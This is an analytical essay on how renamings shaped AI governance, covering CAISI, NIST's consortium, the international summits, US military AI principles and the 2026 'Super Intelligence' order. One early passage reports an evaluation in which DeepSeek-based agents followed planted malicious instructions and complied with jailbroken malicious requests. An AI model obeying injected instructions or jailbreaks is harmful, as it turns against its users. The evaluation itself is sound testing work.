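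The centre's later work offers evidence for both sides. In late 2024 the old institute and its British counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, mainly to measure their abilities in biology and hacking and how well their safeguards held. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. With a common jailbreaking technique, that model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models used for comparison. A safety institute might well have run these tests. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese government's misleading claims, which fits the new instructions much better than the old ones.

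American interest in testing models before release also outlasted the word "safety". In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' access to advanced models before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) adds that earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days.

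### What NIST asked of its partners

CAISI belongs to NIST, the agency that wrote the 2023 risk management framework. NIST also runs a consortium of outside organisations, which it founded the same year. In its original call for members, NIST invited all organisations "interested in AI safety", and more than 280 joined at the start.

In March 2025, three months before the institute changed its name, NIST sent its partners a new agreement. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, republished from WIRED, reports that the agreement no longer included "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills expected of members. The agreement also dropped the task of developing tools to label synthetic content and trace where content comes from, and it asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic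 competitiveness". Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, reported in April that the directive was also reaching scientists inside NIST.

The agreement therefore kept bias as a topic but changed which kind counted. A lender's program that wrongly turns down more black applicants than white ones is a fairness problem, while "ideological bias" suggests a chatbot whose answers favor one political side. A researcher can study both, but the two kinds of research need different data and help different people.

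In May 2026 NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium. NIST said it changed the name because the consortium's scope was now wider, with an emphasis on measurement, innovation and adoption. FedScoop traced the change to the administration's AI Action Plan and described it as part of a "trend away from safety". Some of the earlier work continued. NIST restarted a group on chemical and biological security, and another of the six groups is developing a tool kit for assessing AI's risks and impacts. A third has "Bias Effects" in its name, although its stated subjects are misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, bad reasoning and vulnerability to attack.

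A list of skills can affect the work more directly than an institute's name, because outsiders use the list to decide whether to apply. By October 2026, NIST's published list included security vulnerabilities, explainability, psychometrics and economic analysis, but still none of the three terms. A university group that studies fairness in lending could probably describe itself accurately as experts in "test, evaluation, validation and verification", but it could also conclude that NIST does not want it. Comparing the members who joined before and after March 2025 would show how many groups reached that conclusion.

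### Safety, action and impact

The international AI summits changed their titles over the same period. The table compares the declarations from three of them.

| Summit | Main subject of the declaration | What it offers on safety | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks from the most capable models | A warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
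| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Wide access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration | "Safe" appears in a list of desirable qualities | About 60 signatories, including China but not the United States or Britain |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Development, skills and shared resources | "Secure and trusted AI" is one of seven themes | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain |

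The declarations match their titles, but each host chose the title and the agenda together, so the title is better seen as a summary of the host's priorities than as their cause. India would probably have put development first even at a meeting called a safety summit. The Bletchley text also mentioned fairness, privacy and bias, although its title and best-known sentence drew attention to catastrophe.

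Britain's refusal to sign the Paris summit statement shows that a title can reveal little about the work. The government complained that the statement did not deal enough with national security, and renamed its institute three days later. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, kept both its subject and its name. Bengio's team published the first full edition before the Paris summit and the next one before the New Delhi summit.

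### "Responsible" in the American military

The reverse happened in the American military, where officials kept a word while its meaning changed. In February 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, which required its systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" meant that staff would exercise judgement and care and remain answerable for what they built and used. "Equitable" meant taking deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias. "Governable" included being able to switch off a system that behaved in unintended ways.

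By 2026 the government described responsibility mainly as obedience to a chain of command. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on that June's national security memorandum calls accountability "a central pillar of AI adoption". The chain runs from the American people through the president to the soldier, and commanders and agency heads remain accountable at every level. The *Fact Sheet* also cites a July 2025 order that keeps the government from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas". In 2020, an official who tested a targeting program for errors that fell more often on one ethnic group was carrying out the "equitable" principle. His successor could run the same test and call it a test of accuracy, but might hesitate to propose it.

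The word also stayed in civilian documents. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order on early access to models, uses the phrase "accelerating responsible AI adoption". Here "responsible" describes adoption the government wants to speed up, whereas the research council that examined the British balloon experiment had used the idea to slow scientists down.

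### "Super intelligence" by order

President Trump said in July 2025 that he disliked the name "artificial intelligence" because the technology was not artificial but "genius, pure genius" (Firstpost, *'It's pure genius'*, 2025). On 22 September 2026 he decided to use "super intelligence" in official documents (Walker, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, 2026). The next day, Croxton (*'Super Intelligence'*, 2026) pointed out that this was already a technical term.

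Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September, is close to an experiment in changing only a name. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites and reports. The order changes no statute, places no duty on private companies and has no penalties. It gives the new term the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in existing law. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises that definition, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people.

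An ordinary spam filter fits that definition, so the American government now counts it as super intelligence, though it could never be superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. This difference could confuse voters about legislation. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* mentions a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and a colleague in the House that would ban the development of superintelligence, with penalties like those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. The bill presumably concerns the kind of machine that Russell wanted to ban in 2025, but a voter who learned the word from a government website might think it would ban much ordinary software.

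On the day of the order, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Arnold & Porter's summary begins with controls to monitor "the capabilities and alignment of models". The companies also promised internal checks, outside auditors, a board committee, and controls to prevent models from breaking into computer systems. The commitments are voluntary. Most of them would fit equally well under "safety" or "security", and engineers can carry them out without regard to the title.

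The American and Chinese governments gave different names to the same dialogue. After Trump's talks with Xi Jinping, the American government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September and said that both sides had agreed to the term. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Beijing said that it valued Washington's use of the new term, which does not commit China to using it. Trump told reporters that Xi "loves it", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Far bigger than internet’*. The two governments can presumably discuss the same accidents under either title, but they will have trouble if one proposes limits on "super intelligence" before they have agreed what it is.

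In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the group has 120 days to study issues such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies report breaches, and finds some substance behind the "comic branding". NIST also edited its invitation to join the NIST AI Consortium, and the invitation now asks for expertise in "Super Intelligence Metrology". The consortium has kept its name, and the form at the bottom of the invitation still asks applicants what AI expertise they have.

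Trump has gone further than his order. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". On 28 November he wrote that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory. *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the post, in which Trump did not specify who would have to use the term. The SEC would be an awkward choice to impose this rule because in 2024 it fined two investment firms a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI, and the rule would require firms to exaggerate by calling even a spam filter super intelligence.

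The order also required the president's science adviser to propose a legal definition of the term within 60 days, a deadline that fell on the day of that post. If Congress adopted a broader or narrower definition, laws that refer to artificial intelligence could apply to different products. The change of name would then have changed the work of many companies, but only because legislators had also changed the meaning.

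### Experiments on wording

Researchers outside AI have shown that a name can change what people say they believe. In *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011) asked 2,267 Americans whether the phenomenon was happening, using one of the two names at random for each person. The table shows the share who thought it was real.

| Group | "Global warming" | "Climate change" | Difference |
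|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 67.7% | 74.0% | 6.3 points |
| Republicans | 44.0% | 60.2% | 16.2 points |
| Democrats | 86.9% | 86.4% | −0.5 points |

In the climate study, the effect was large for one party and almost absent for the other. Something similar could happen with "AI safety" now that American politicians have taken sides over the word, but the study can't establish that.

There is some evidence that names for the technology itself affect how people see it. In two studies with 397 and 622 participants, reported in *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, Langer and colleagues (2022) found that the name given to an automated decision-making system affected how complex people thought it was and how far they trusted it. "Super intelligence" could plausibly change people's impressions too, although nobody seems to have tested it. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist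 quoted in The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, called the term "just marketing" and thought it was very much in developers' interests. Simon Coghlan, an ethicist in Melbourne, told the BBC that it exaggerates what present systems can do and doubted that it would stick.

The effects of the field's names also seem to be untested. No published experiment appears to have described the same AI project to different people as "safety", "security", "alignment" or "responsible AI" and compared their reactions. Hoes and Gilardi varied the risks in their headlines, not the name of the field. Opinion polls don't measure the effect of the name either. Tom's Hardware cites one in which 79% of Americans considered AI safety more important than having the most advanced models, but one respondent may have been thinking of a chatbot that harms children and another of human extinction.

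Such an experiment would be cheap. Suppose about half the public would support public money for a given project, and researchers want a good chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two names. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed for each name as

16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 1,600,

so 3,200 people would be enough to compare "safety" with "security". It would be more informative, and harder, to run the same test on officials who award grants.

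### How a name could steer money

Names probably matter most to people who know little else about an institute. A graduate choosing an employer, or a legislator reading one line in a budget, may know only its name. If the name includes "security", a legislator who wants to cut spending on "woke" research will probably leave its funding alone, and one who wants to protect job applicants from discrimination may not think to ask the institute for help. Over several years, such decisions could change who works there.

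People inside an institute are harder to influence this way. They already have instructions, contracts and unfinished experiments. A scientist who was testing whether models could help people make biological weapons on 13 February 2025 could continue the next day under the new name. The British and American cases mostly support this view. Both institutes dropped or added work where their governments told them to, and otherwise did much the same as before.

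Work can even survive because of a new name. By 2025 "safety" had opponents in Washington, and an institute that kept the word might have lost its budget. Supporters of the American centre could reasonably accept a dull name if it kept the centre open. But a future minister may take the word "security" literally and ask why the institute pays mathematicians to study alignment, and its director will then have to defend work that the name no longer describes.

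Budgets would be better evidence than announcements. If names influence funding, other British public funders should also have cut their spending on AI bias research after February 2025, whereas if only the instructions to the institute mattered, the cuts should be limited to the institute's own work.
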